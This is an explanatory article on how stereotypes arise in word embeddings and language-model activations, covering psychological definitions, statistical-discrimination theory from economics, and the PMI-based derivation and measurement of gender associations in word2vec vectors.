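# Stereotypes in learned representations: how they arise, how they are measured and how they are reduced

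## What stereotypes, embeddings and proxies are

Stereotypes in learned representations are associations between social groups and traits that a machine-learning system acquires from its training data and stores in its representations. To process a word, a photograph or a job applicant, the system first turns it into a list of numbers, called its representation. Training sets these numbers according to regularities in very large amounts of human-made material. If words about family appear near mentions of women more often than near mentions of men, the numbers for "woman" will tend to end up close to the numbers for "family". Search engines, translation programs, hiring tools and chatbots all use such representations, so computer scientists try to find out which associations they contain, how strong these are, and whether removing them damages the other information in the representations.

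In the early 1970s, economists began studying a related problem called statistical discrimination. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but can often see the applicant's sex or race and may guess from the group's average. *Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes this as replacing the individual's score with a single score for the whole group. Group membership then serves as a proxy, an observable feature that stands in for a relevant one the decision-maker cannot see. A trained model also uses the information it has to predict information it lacks, so the two literatures belong together.

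### Stereotypes

The word "stereotype" originally meant a metal plate for printing pages, and the journalist Walter Lippmann gave it its present sense in 1922. In the best-known early measurements, the psychologists Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly asked Princeton students in 1933 to tick the traits that described each of ten racial and ethnic groups. Seventy-eight per cent described Germans as scientific-minded, and 54% described Turks as cruel. *The Psychology of Stereotyping* (Schneider, 2004) recounts this history and lists fourteen definitions that do not agree on, for example, whether the belief must be mistaken or widely shared.

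Schneider drops all of these conditions and defines stereotypes only as "qualities perceived to be associated with particular groups or categories of people". The argument for this minimal definition is that stereotypes closely resemble other generalisations. It is sensible to fear bears even though most encounters with them end without harm, so being false in most cases does not distinguish stereotypes from other beliefs. It is also unclear whether people form accurate and inaccurate beliefs about groups in different ways. Negativity does not work as a criterion either, because the same trait can be praise or an insult. Nearly half of a later sample of Princeton students described Jews as ambitious, and whether they meant this as a compliment depends on what else they had in mind.

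Philosophers also disagree about whether stereotypes are harmful by definition. Erin Beeghly's book *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025) defends a broad definition and, according to Puddifoot's *Book Review* (2026), rejects accounts on which stereotypes are pernicious by nature because they miss too many cases. Computer scientists often prefer a narrower definition. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines stereotypes as associations that ascribe fixed characteristics to individuals because of their group, and that often reinforce prejudice and limit people's opportunities. This is closer to what people object to, but the broad definition is more convenient for work on machines, because a researcher can measure the strength of an association in a set of numbers before anyone has decided whether it is false or unjust.

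A stereotype here is a generalised association between a social group and a trait, applied to the group's members whether or not it fits them. It may be flattering ("Asians are good at math") or insulting, and it may be roughly right or quite wrong. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) counts "the Dutch are tall" among the fairly accurate ones. The belief that the Irish have red hair is less accurate, since only about 10% of them do. The paper also discusses the belief that Florida residents are elderly, which reflects a real difference between states but is wrong about most residents. Only about 17% of them are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44. But people over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, and Bordalo and colleagues argue that this difference is what comes to mind when people think of Floridians.

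Stereotypes can therefore be inaccurate in several ways. A belief may put a group in the wrong place on a scale, as when someone thinks professors are conservative when they are liberal. It may get the group's average right but misjudge how much its members vary. Even an accurate belief about a group leads to mistakes when someone applies it to one person. Schneider also distinguishes stereotypes, which are beliefs, from prejudice, which is a feeling about people because of their group, and from discrimination, which is the unjustified use of group membership in judging them.

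### Words as vectors

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model has learned for a word or other item. Items that people use in similar ways have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number has a meaning that a person could name. To show the arithmetic with just three numbers, suppose a model has learned (3, 1, 1) for "he", (1, 3, 1) for "she" and (1, 2, 2) for "nurse".

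The inner product of two vectors comes from multiplying them place by place and adding the results. For "nurse" and "she" it is 1×1 + 2×3 + 2×1 = 9. For "nurse" and "he" it is 1×3 + 2×1 + 2×1 = 7. A larger inner product means that the vectors agree more, but it also grows when either vector is simply longer, and length can reflect something irrelevant such as how common a word is. Cosine similarity corrects for that by dividing the inner product by the two lengths:

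cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, which is 3 for "nurse" and about 3.32 for both pronouns. The cosine similarity of "nurse" and "she" is 9 / (3 × 3.32), or about 0.90, compared with 0.70 for "nurse" and "he". Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and is 0 for vectors at right angles.

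A direction is a line through this space along which some attribute varies. The simplest way to get one for gender is to subtract "he" from "she", number by number, which leaves (−2, 2, 0). Whatever the two words share cancels out, as the third number does here. The inner product of any other word with this difference is positive if the word leans towards "she" and negative if it leans towards "he". With two more invented words, the toy model looks like this.

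| Word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Inner product with "she" minus "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (2, 1, 2) | 0.90 | 0.70 | −2 |
| teacher | (2, 2, 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| nurse | (1, 2, 2) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2 |

A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction, so researchers often combine several pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". A word can lean toward one gender without reflecting a stereotype. "Mother" should lie on the side of "she" because being female is part of its meaning, but the same lean in "nurse" is a stereotype because the word doesn't specify gender.

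### Activations, pre-training and post-training

The older kind of embedding is fixed, so the model uses the same vector for "nurse" in every sentence. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but then passes it through a series of layers, most of which mix in information from the surrounding words. The vector a layer produces for a given piece of input is called an activation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the small model that *It's How You Ask* (2026) examines, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,072 numbers. In a model of this type, a word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it, so "nurse" has different activations in "he works as a nurse" and "she works as a nurse".

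A word's activations depend on the sentence around it, so context can correct a stereotype, but it is not guaranteed to. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), on a Dutch language model, advises caution about claims that such models are sensitive to context. Stereotypes are also harder to measure in activations than in fixed embeddings, which have only one vector per word to inspect. A researcher studying activations has to choose a sentence and a layer, and the answer may depend on both.

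Language models are trained in two main stages. In pre-training, the model predicts missing or upcoming words in a huge amount of text, and after each batch of predictions a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right words more probable. The model learns whatever patterns improve its predictions, so if "she" follows "nurse" more often than "he" does in the text, it tends to learn that too. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and keep to certain norms, commonly using example answers and people's ratings of the model's own answers.

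Models can pick up stereotypes in either pre-training or post-training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says that a model may encode assumptions about who is qualified, employable or creditworthy during pre-training, and that post-training can teach it to prefer the annotators' own norms of professionalism and appropriate behaviour. An annotator who finds one dialect unprofessional can pass that judgement on to the model without mentioning a group. This division between the stages may not be exact, and experiments are needed to measure how much each contributes.

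### Two kinds of harm

Allocative harm, also called allocational harm, occurs when a system distributes jobs, loans, housing or other goods unfairly between groups. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) credits the distinction to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Its examples of representational harm include search engines returning more images of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Such results may affect what people believe about the groups, and so the groups' standing, even though no one loses a job or a loan.

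*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) describes representational harms as often leading to allocative ones. It adds that representational harms can also do damage in their own right, since people have long used stereotypes to justify oppression.

Researchers disagree about where representational harm begins. Abbasi and colleagues follow the researcher Kate Crawford, who argued in 2017 that representing Black people as inherently more criminal is a harm whether or not anyone uses that representation to make a hiring decision. On this view, a vector can be harmful even when no system is using it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, place the harm in the real-world effects that a system's behaviour has on people. The second view seems easier to defend, because vectors that never influence an output affect nobody, but under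 it researchers must show an effect and not only an association. Crawford's view has a practical advantage, because one set of vectors may go into many products, and inspecting the vectors takes less work than following every product.

### Learning, holding and acting on an association

Three claims about a model are easy to confuse but need different evidence. The first is that the model has learned that an association exists in text, for example that people tend to picture nurses as women. This is accurate information about what people write, and a teacher or historian might want a model to provide it. The second is that the model applies the association to a particular person, so that when it processes a sentence about a nurse called Alex, with no further details, its activations already lean towards representing Alex as a woman. The third is that the association affects the model's output,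 for instance when it ranks Maria above Mark for a nursing post although their applications are otherwise identical.

Psychologists have had much the same difficulty with people. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, tried to separate knowing a cultural stereotype from endorsing it. Forty white psychology students listed the content of the cultural stereotype of Black people, regardless of their own beliefs, and then filled in a questionnaire on racial attitudes. Devine divided them by their scores into 21 more prejudiced and 19 less prejudiced students. The two groups' lists were similar, and two judges could not reliably tell from a list which group its writer belonged to. This suggests that the two groups knew the same stereotype, but forty people is a small sample for showing this. For example, "athletic" appeared on 75% of the more prejudiced students' lists and 50% of the others',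 but the difference was not statistically significant.

In one of Devine's other two studies, students could not consciously monitor the stereotype's influence, and both the more and the less prejudiced judged a person's ambiguous behaviour in line with it. In the other, students had the chance to reflect, and only the less prejudiced held back stereotyped thoughts and replaced them with thoughts about equality. So a person who knows a stereotype and rejects it may still be influenced by it when they are not monitoring its effect.

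Researchers have no settled account of what it would mean for a language model to endorse a stereotype, so they study its activations and behaviour instead. For activations, they often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute such as gender from them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a high probe score shows that the information is available, but not how much it shapes the representation. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) acknowledges that its own probes have this limit, and that showing a model uses the information would require changing the activations and observing the effect on the text.

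A model can apparently respond to a proxy for an attribute even when an explicit label for it has no effect. In *It's How You Ask*, a probe could weakly detect the gender of the name signed at the end of a prompt, but the name did not affect what the model wrote. A gender-associated feature of the prompt's wording was much easier to detect, and it did change the output. Deleting names from prompts may therefore not prevent stereotyping.

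Evidence that a model holds or acts on an association does not show whether the association is true. A model that puts the chance that a Floridian is old at about 17% matches the population, while one that puts it at 40% amplifies a real difference. Other associations don't reflect a real difference at all. Schneider cites a 1936 study of Armenian workers in Southern California, whom people stereotyped as dishonest troublemakers although their legal records were generally better than the average worker's. A model trained on letters by people who held this stereotype might match its training text exactly and still be wrong about Armenians, so anyone who claims that a model amplifies an association has to specify whether they are comparing the model with its training text or with the population.

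*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) sorted 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that more than half check for a correlation without specifying whether the concern is with facts or with values. A correlation alone doesn't show whether a model's link between a group and a trait matches a real statistic, exaggerates one or has no statistical basis, and most of the later disputes depend on that distinction.

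## Economic theory: using a group as a proxy for a person

Economists have several explanations for why an employer might treat two equally able applicants from different groups differently. The oldest is that the employer dislikes one of the groups. In the others, the employer dislikes neither group but guesses an applicant's ability from a belief about the applicant's group. That belief may be accurate, exaggerated or wrong, and in one theory it is accurate only because employers act on it. The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the employer learns more about the individual, so data can help tell some of them apart.

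### Discrimination from dislike

Gary Becker set out the theory of taste-based discrimination in 1957. In his model, Black and white workers are equally productive, but employers dislike hiring Black workers, some more than others, and act as if each such hire carried an extra cost. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) gives the main objection, which Kenneth Arrow stated most clearly. Employers without the dislike can run more profitable businesses, so they should eventually take over a competitive market. Later economists replied that looking for a job takes time. If some employers will not hire Black applicants, each further week of searching is worth less to those applicants, so they accept lower wages, and even unprejudiced employers can offer them less. In both versions, telling a prejudiced employer more about an applicant's ability should not remove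 the gap between Black and white workers, because the employer's dislike does not depend on beliefs about ability.

### Weighing a score against a group average

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, showed how an employer with no dislike of anyone could still discriminate. He compared the employer to a traveller in a strange town who never eats at the hotel. The hotel would sometimes have served the better dinner, but finding out takes effort, and the rule is sensible if the traveller believes that the hotel is worse at least half the time. If learning about each applicant is expensive, an employer who believes that one group is less qualified on average can follow a similar rule about race or sex.

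Phelps then made this exact. Every applicant takes a test, and the score equals the applicant's true ability plus a random error. Ability and error both follow a bell curve, and the error averages zero. An unusually high score probably owes something to luck, so the employer's best guess lies between the score and the average for the applicant's group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated the model in a form that is easier to work with:

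estimate = r × score + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the reliability of the score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability:

r = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of error)

If the variance of ability is 90 and the variance of the error is 60, r is 90/150, or 0.6. A test that cuts the error variance to 10 raises r to 0.9. If the test is perfect, r is 1 and the group mean drops out of the formula, while a worthless test makes r 0, so every applicant's estimated ability is the group mean.

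Suppose that group A has a mean ability of 60 and group B a mean of 50, and that one applicant from each group scores 70. If r is 0.6, the employer's estimate is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66 for the applicant from A and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50 = 62 for the applicant from B. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 69 and 68. The gap between the estimates for two applicants with the same score is (1 − r) times the difference between the group means, so it shrinks as individual information improves.

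The estimates can differ even when the group means are the same. If both groups average 50, but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, the estimate for an applicant who scores 70 is 66 in group A and 58 in group B.

| Estimates for applicants who score 70 | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means of 60 and 50, r = 0.6 for both | 66 | 62 | 4 |
| Means of 60 and 50, r = 0.9 for both | 69 | 68 | 1 |
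| Means of 50 for both, r = 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B | 66 | 58 | 8 |

Phelps allowed for tests to be either more or less reliable for Black applicants than for white applicants. Aigner and Cain thought it more realistic that they are less reliable, and pointed to research in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a US college entrance exam, predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students.

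### Whether this counts as discrimination

Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps had described economic discrimination, which they defined as unequal pay for groups of equal average ability. In the example with equal means and unequal reliability, the estimate for an applicant from group B is 8 points below that for an applicant from group A when both score 70, but 8 points above when both score 30 (42 for B and 34 for A). These differences cancel out, so the average estimate is 50 for both groups. With means of 60 and 50, each group is again paid, on average, what it produces. Paying everyone with the same score the same wage would, by their definition, discriminate against group A.

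This is correct about averages, but able people in group B are still at a disadvantage. Someone whose true ability is 70 will score 70 on average, and so will get an average estimate of 62 in group B and 66 in group A. The employer underrates both, since 70 is above the mean of either group, but underrates the member of B by twice as much. Aigner and Cain called this an apparent paradox and attributed it to imperfect information and the assumed difference in means. Onuchic distinguishes discrimination between individuals from discrimination between groups. When the groups are equally able, Phelps's basic model produces only discrimination between individuals.

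The group gap returns if employers hire only people whose estimated ability reaches a cutoff, as they often do. Aigner and Cain worked out an extreme version of this case. In a milder version, both groups have a mean ability of 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the reliabilities are 0.8 for group A and 0.4 for group B, and the cutoff is an estimate of 60. A member of group A then needs a score of 62.5, and a member of group B needs 75. About 13% of group A reach the cutoff but only about 6% of group B, although the groups are identical in ability and the employer has accurate beliefs about both. Aigner and Cain noted that this description fits college admissions better than most jobs.

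Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike risk. Such an employer pays a worker less when the estimate of their productivity is uncertain, as well as when it is low. Estimates are more uncertain for the group with the less reliable test, so that group earns less on average. But Aigner and Cain doubted that this could explain much of the pay gap between Black and white workers with the same schooling. The gap was perhaps 10 to 30 per cent, which seemed to them too large to be due to risk aversion. Large firms can absorb the losses from a few bad hires, and a pay penalty that large should create a market for better tests.

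### Beliefs that make themselves true

Phelps took the groups' abilities as given. Arrow (1973) let workers decide whether to acquire skills, and found that employers' belief that the groups differ in skill could then cause that difference. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, developed this into a model of who gets the better jobs. In the model, two groups have the same distribution of training costs. Workers choose whether to train and then take an imperfect test. The employer sees each worker's test result and group, but not whether the worker trained. All workers want the better job, but the employer wants to give it only to those who trained.

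One of their examples uses a test with three results, illustrated here with invented numbers. The better job is worth 100 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 across workers. Trained workers pass the test 30% of the time and get an unclear result 70% of the time. Untrained workers fail 70% of the time and get an unclear result 30% of the time. The employer loses twice as much by putting an untrained worker in the job as it gains from a trained one, so it should promote a worker only if the chance that the worker is trained is above two-thirds.

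Suppose that the employer thinks well of group A and promotes its members even when their results are unclear. A trained member of A is then certain to be promoted, and an untrained one has a 30% chance. Training raises the chance by 70 percentage points, which is worth 70, so the 70% of workers whose training costs less than that will train. Trained workers with unclear results make up 49% of the group and untrained ones 9%. About 84% of the workers with unclear results are therefore trained, so the employer is right to promote them.

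Suppose the employer thinks badly of group B and promotes only its members who pass. Training raises a worker's chance of promotion from 0 to 30%, so only 30% train. Half of those with unclear results are trained, which is below the two-thirds threshold, so the employer was right to turn them down. The two groups began identical, and the employer's beliefs about both are accurate. An outsider looking only at the records would find that members of B are less qualified, but Coate and Loury pointed out that it would be a mistake to attribute this to the group's inherent limitations.

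The outcome for group B is also wasteful, because in Coate and Loury's model both workers and employers would be better off if employers had the more favourable belief and workers trained accordingly. But no employer can achieve this alone, because workers train before they know which employer they will meet. If every employer had to give both groups the same benefit of the doubt, both would train at the same rate and the stereotype would disappear. Coate and Loury thought such a rule would be hard to enforce, since a regulator would need to see everything the employer saw.

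They therefore studied a rule that requires equal rates of promotion. Under some conditions, the rule removes the stereotype. Under others, employers meet the target by lowering the standard for group B, whose members then have less reason to train, so the employers' low opinion of them survives. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) tested both outcomes in a laboratory. It easily reproduced the first but not the second, because participants invested more than the theory predicts.

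Aigner and Cain had earlier questioned whether outcomes of this kind could last. Discussing a related model by Michael Spence, they suggested that workers who know they are able could make private deals with employers, such as accepting a lower wage in return for an easier standard. The strength of this objection depends on whether employers would believe such offers.

### Exaggerated and mistaken beliefs

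In all of these models, employers are right about the groups on average. Bordalo and colleagues object that such theories leave out the main problem with stereotypes, their frequent inaccuracy. Their alternative starts from the habit of memory that leads people to believe Floridians are elderly. When people are asked what a group is like, they tend to answer the easier question of what sets it apart, and so give its distinctive traits too much weight.

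The measure of how distinctive a trait is for a group is the representativeness ratio, its share in that group divided by its share in a comparison group. In one version of the model, the believed share is

believed share ∝ true share × (representativeness ratio)^ρ

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 100%. The number ρ (rho) sets the strength of the distortion, and beliefs are accurate when ρ = 0.

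Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another have some trait. For the first group, the representativeness ratio is 30/20 = 1.5 for having the trait and 70/80 = 0.875 for lacking it. At ρ = 1, the group's weights are 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for having the trait and 0.7 × 0.875 = 0.6125 for lacking it. Dividing 0.45 by the sum of the two weights gives a believed share of about 42%. At ρ = 2 the believed share is about 56%, so an observer thinks that most of the group has the trait, although only 30% does. The same calculation lowers the believed share in the second group below the true 20%.

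| | True share | Believed at ρ = 1 | Believed at ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| Second group | 20% | 13% | 8% |

These beliefs exaggerate a real difference between the groups. If the two shares were equal, both ratios would be 1 and the beliefs would match the true shares, so the model cannot explain a stereotype with no basis. The belief also depends on the comparison group. If 40% of that group had the trait, the same 30% would be perceived as about 22% at ρ = 1.

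Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence with groups of everyday objects. When they changed only the comparison group, participants' estimates of the other group moved towards whatever had become distinctive about it. In survey data on American politics, people exaggerated the differences between Democrats and Republicans, and did so more on issues where the representativeness ratios were more extreme. In other research they review, beliefs about age groups also tend towards exaggeration, but many studies of race and gender have found roughly accurate beliefs, while others have found that people overstate or understate the differences.

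Economists call it inaccurate statistical discrimination when a decision-maker uses a group as a proxy for a person but is wrong about the group. Aigner and Cain thought such errors would not last, because an employer who overrates white workers will overpay them and lose business to better-informed rivals. They conceded that this argument fails if all employers make the same mistake.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr found evidence of such mistakes when they studied laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Their research indicated that these laws reduced callbacks for Black applicants, the news site Quartz reported. The most likely reason was that employers who could no longer ask about records assumed that Black applicants had one. Black applicants in the places studied were only slightly more likely than white applicants to have a record, so the assumption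 was badly exaggerated. The result also fits the prediction about individual information, since the racial gap in callbacks was smaller when employers could see whether an applicant had a record.

Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, analysed how better information about individual workers affects a group's average pay when employers hold mistaken beliefs about the group. Better information lets employers match workers to tasks more efficiently, which never lowers the group's average pay. It also reduces the influence of the mistaken belief, which can raise or lower average pay. Suppose half of a group is skilled but employers believe that 60% are, and that skilled workers produce 1 and unskilled workers 0. The group's average pay is 0.6 when employers know nothing about individuals and 0.5 when they know everything.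 A group that employers underrate gains from the same information.

Experience doesn't always correct an employer's beliefs, because an employer learns only about the people it hires. Onuchic describes a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici in which one of two workers starts with a very slightly better reputation and so gets the first chance. In scientific research, where employers learn mainly from successes, a worker who produces nothing soon loses the advantage and the other gets a turn. With airline pilots, employers learn mainly from failures, so the favoured pilot keeps the job until something goes wrong, and the employer may never find out how good the other one was.

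### Objections to the theory

Many people object that using group averages rationally can still be unfair, and Phelps agreed. He did not claim to know how much discrimination was statistical, but wrote that it was "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". Starr told Quartz that there is no moral or legal distinction between disliking a group and making negative assumptions about it, and she would prefer economists to use the word "stereotyping". The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists statistical profiling as a type of discrimination, along with intentional discrimination, subtle discrimination and discriminatory practices within organisations.

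American employment law does not define discrimination as the economists do. The statistician Joseph Gastwirth explained in the journal *Law and Inequality* in the early 1990s that Title VII, the main federal statute, prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, sex, religion or national origin. An employer who rates a woman lower because women on average leave sooner has still treated her differently because of her sex. The Supreme Court has also distinguished cases about an employer's intentions from cases about a practice's consequences, so a decision that ignores group membership is not necessarily lawful. Aigner and Cain accepted that legal definitions need not match theirs, and that paying people what they are expected to produce is not necessarily good social policy.

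They were less sympathetic to the complaint that people should be judged as individuals. They argued that a test score also places a person in a group, the people with that score, and that an employer who uses it is relying on that group's average. Employers therefore cannot avoid generalising, but it does not follow that race is as acceptable a basis for it as a test score, and the law treats the two differently.

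Another objection, which the economist Bill Spriggs made to Quartz, is that statistical discrimination theory leaves out history, as though employers had decided out of nowhere that race was informative. Slavery, segregated schools and restrictions on voting created many of the differences that employers now observe. An employer who relies on an accurate average can therefore further disadvantage people whom earlier discrimination has already harmed. Phelps had seen part of this problem, noting that an employer's experience might come from workers hired on worse terms. Aigner and Cain called the earlier harm premarket discrimination and distinguished it from what employers do. Timothy Taylor, another economist whom Quartz interviewed, admitted that economists tend to study one cause at a time and may miss the whole, but said that this helps policymakers decide what to tackle first. Separating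 the causes helps to show what an employer does wrong, but it is a poor reason to call the result fair.

The sociologist Mario Small raised the further possibility that statistical discrimination can hide dislike. A manager may change a decision after learning more about a Black applicant, but prejudice could still explain why the manager was sceptical at first.

Reading about the theory may also make people stereotype more. In an experiment published in 2020, András Tilcsik recruited 2,500 Americans with managerial experience and gave each of them one of four texts, on statistical discrimination, statistical discrimination with a critical commentary, taste-based discrimination, or an unrelated topic. Participants then chose four of ten candidates for a job, knowing little more than their first names, degrees, grades and work experience. According to a summary by the Institute for Gender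 and the Economy, those who read about statistical discrimination without the commentary thought stereotypes more accurate and stereotyping more acceptable. Their teams averaged 55% men, while the control groups chose equal numbers of men and women. The critical commentary reduced these effects. Without it, the difference from an equal split was 0.2 more men per team of four, and the hiring was hypothetical, but the participants had read only one short text.

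Onuchic answers the charge that economists justify discrimination by pointing out that only some of the theories describe it as efficient. In Arrow's account it is a failure of coordination that leaves employers and workers worse off, and in several newer models employers keep relying on poor information that they could improve. The theories also give almost no guidance on which groups an employer should tell apart. This is a fair defence, but Tilcsik's results suggest that readers who meet only the efficient version may wrongly conclude that discrimination is justified.

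### Signs of rational proxy use

A machine-learning model that rates applicants could behave like any of these employers. If it uses groups as rational proxies, then given only an applicant's group, it should return that group's true average, which was 60 or 50 in the earlier example. The gap between its ratings of applicants from different groups should shrink as information about the individuals improves, from 10 points with no score to 4 at a reliability of 0.6, 1 at a reliability of 0.9 and zero when the information is perfect.

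Both signs are needed. A model with exaggerated estimates of the group means, such as 65 and 45, would also show a shrinking gap, from 20 points to 8 and then 2. Only a comparison with the true means would reveal the error. A model that had learned something like the dislike Becker described might estimate both groups' abilities correctly and still mark one group down, and that penalty would remain however good the information became.

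| Explanation | Beliefs about the groups | Gap as individual information improves |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike (Becker) | Can be accurate | Part of it remains |
| Accurate proxy (Phelps) | Accurate | Shrinks to nothing |
| Self-fulfilling belief (Arrow, Coate and Loury) | Accurate, because of how employers act | Shrinks to nothing |
| Exaggerated difference (Bordalo and colleagues) | Too far apart | Starts larger, then shrinks to nothing |

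The last column describes estimates of ability for applicants who look equally good on paper, assuming the decision-maker weighs individual information correctly. Real employers may fit several rows at once. Lang and Lehmann concluded in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* that no single theory yet explains the racial gaps in both wages and employment.

Better information can widen the gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions even as it narrows the gap in estimates. Suppose that an employer hires anyone with an estimate above 65 and believes the mean is 60 for group A and 50 for group B. With no test, it hires nobody. Now suppose that one applicant from each group scores 70 on a test. If the test's reliability is 0.6, the employer hires only the applicant from group A, and if it is 0.9, the employer hires both. The gap in hiring appears and then disappears, while the gap in estimates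 falls throughout. Escudé and colleagues likewise found that better information can widen pay gaps between equally skilled groups when employers misjudge them. A researcher who sees only a model's decisions could therefore fail to recognize that it is using group membership as a rational proxy, and also needs the model's scores or stated probabilities.

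## Mathematical models of stereotypes in vectors

In the economic theories, employers learn about groups from the workers they have hired. Word embeddings are learned only from text, and for one widely used method, a short derivation shows how associations in the text end up in the vectors. Other mathematical models start with people already described by a set of features, and show how a distorted record, a simplified rule or too few categories can hide the differences between members of a group.

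### From word counts to vectors

The method is skip-gram with negative sampling, which became popular through a program called word2vec. The program goes through a text and pairs each word with its contexts, the words within a few places on either side. Every word has one vector for its appearances as the central word and another for its appearances as a context. For each real pair, the program also makes k fake ones by joining the same central word to contexts it draws at random. It then adjusts the vectors to distinguish real pairs from fake ones as well as possible, estimating the chance that a pair is real as

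chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where x is the inner product of the word's vector and the context's vector.

Suppose that "nurse" and "hospital" form a real pair 20 times, while the random draws produce the same pair 5 times. The best estimate of the chance that such a pair is real is 20/25, or 0.8, and the formula gives 0.8 when x is log(20/5), about 1.39. (All logarithms here are natural.) In general, the best inner product is the logarithm of the number of real pairs divided by the number of fake ones. The random draws produce a pair k times as often as it would occur if its two words were independent, so

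word · context = PMI(word, context) − log k

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than they would if independent. If k is 5 in the example, independence would produce the pair once, so its PMI is log 20, or about 3.00, and subtracting log 5 leaves 1.39. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, published this derivation. It meant that word2vec was approximating a statistic that computational linguists already used to measure association.

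The PMI of "nurse" and "he" equals log[p(nurse | he) / p(nurse)], where p(nurse | he) is the probability of finding "nurse" in a context of "he". Subtracting the inner product of "nurse" and "she" from that of "nurse" and "he" cancels both log k and p(nurse), and leaves

nurse · (he − she) = log[p(nurse | he) / p(nurse | she)]

If "nurse" appears in 2 of every 10,000 contexts of "he" and 10 of every 10,000 of "she", the value is log(1/5), or about −1.6. A negative value means the word is more common around "she", and 0 means it is equally common around both pronouns. A text with far more of one pronoun doesn't skew the value, because each probability is a share of one pronoun's contexts.

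The ratio inside the logarithm is a representativeness ratio like the one in Bordalo and colleagues' theory, but it compares mentions in text rather than people. If a town had equal numbers of male and female nurses but its newspaper wrote about the women five times as often, the ratio would be 1 among the nurses and 1/5 in the newspaper. The pronoun also may not refer to the nurse. "He thanked the nurse" counts as an occurrence of "nurse" near "he" if the program looks at least three words to each side.

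The formula is only approximately true of real embeddings because it assumes that every inner product can take its best value independently of the others, which would require very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings on English Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and vectors of 100 to 1,000 numbers. These embeddings missed the best possible value of the training objective by 6% to 39%, depending on the length of the vectors and on k. Training also fits common pairs better than rare ones, since errors on common pairs affect the objective more. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which no inner product can match.

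Word2vec also draws its fake contexts somewhat more evenly than in proportion to their frequencies, which adds the same constant to every word's gender value. If "he" is three times as common as "she", this shifts every value by about 0.27 towards "he". The ranking of words stays the same, but 0 no longer marks a neutral word.

The derivation uses context vectors for "he" and "she", but researchers usually discard these and keep only the word vectors, so using word vectors in the formula is a further approximation. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that, under certain conditions, the two sets of vectors differ only by a constant factor, which they expected to be close to 1. The derivation also applies only to fixed embeddings. Language models too learn from which words occur together, but they learn from a different task,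 so their activations need not follow this formula.

### Comparing the vectors with the text

Ethayarajh and colleagues used the link with PMI to create a measure called the relational inner product association (RIPA), which they proposed as a replacement for the most common association test. It is

RIPA = word · b

where b is a vector of length 1 that points along the relation of interest. For a single pair such as "he" and "she", b is the difference between their vectors divided by its length, so RIPA is the log ratio above divided by a number that depends only on the pair. For several pairs, b is the first principal component of their differences, the single direction that captures as much of them as possible. A researcher can calculate from word counts what RIPA would be if the vectors reproduced the text perfectly, and then compare this with the RIPA of the actual vectors.

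They made this comparison for skip-gram embeddings trained on Wikipedia and averaged over ten word pairs, such as "woman" and "man". The table shows the average strength of the gender association, regardless of which gender it favours.

| Words | Number | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-specific by definition, such as "queen" | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Gender-stereotyped, such as "nurse" | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
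| Drawn at random from the rest, such as "speed" | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

On average, the random words were no more gendered in the vectors than in the training text. The embedding amplified the gender associations of the other two kinds of word, and both increases were statistically significant. "Nurse", for example, went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the vectors, with negative values again meaning female. But "doctor" leaned slightly female in the text, at −0.135, and less so in the vectors, at −0.059, while "architect" went from slightly female, at −0.063, to male, at 0.162. The figure for "doctor" in the text does not mean that most doctors mentioned there were women, because these figures compare the words around each gender and do not count doctors.

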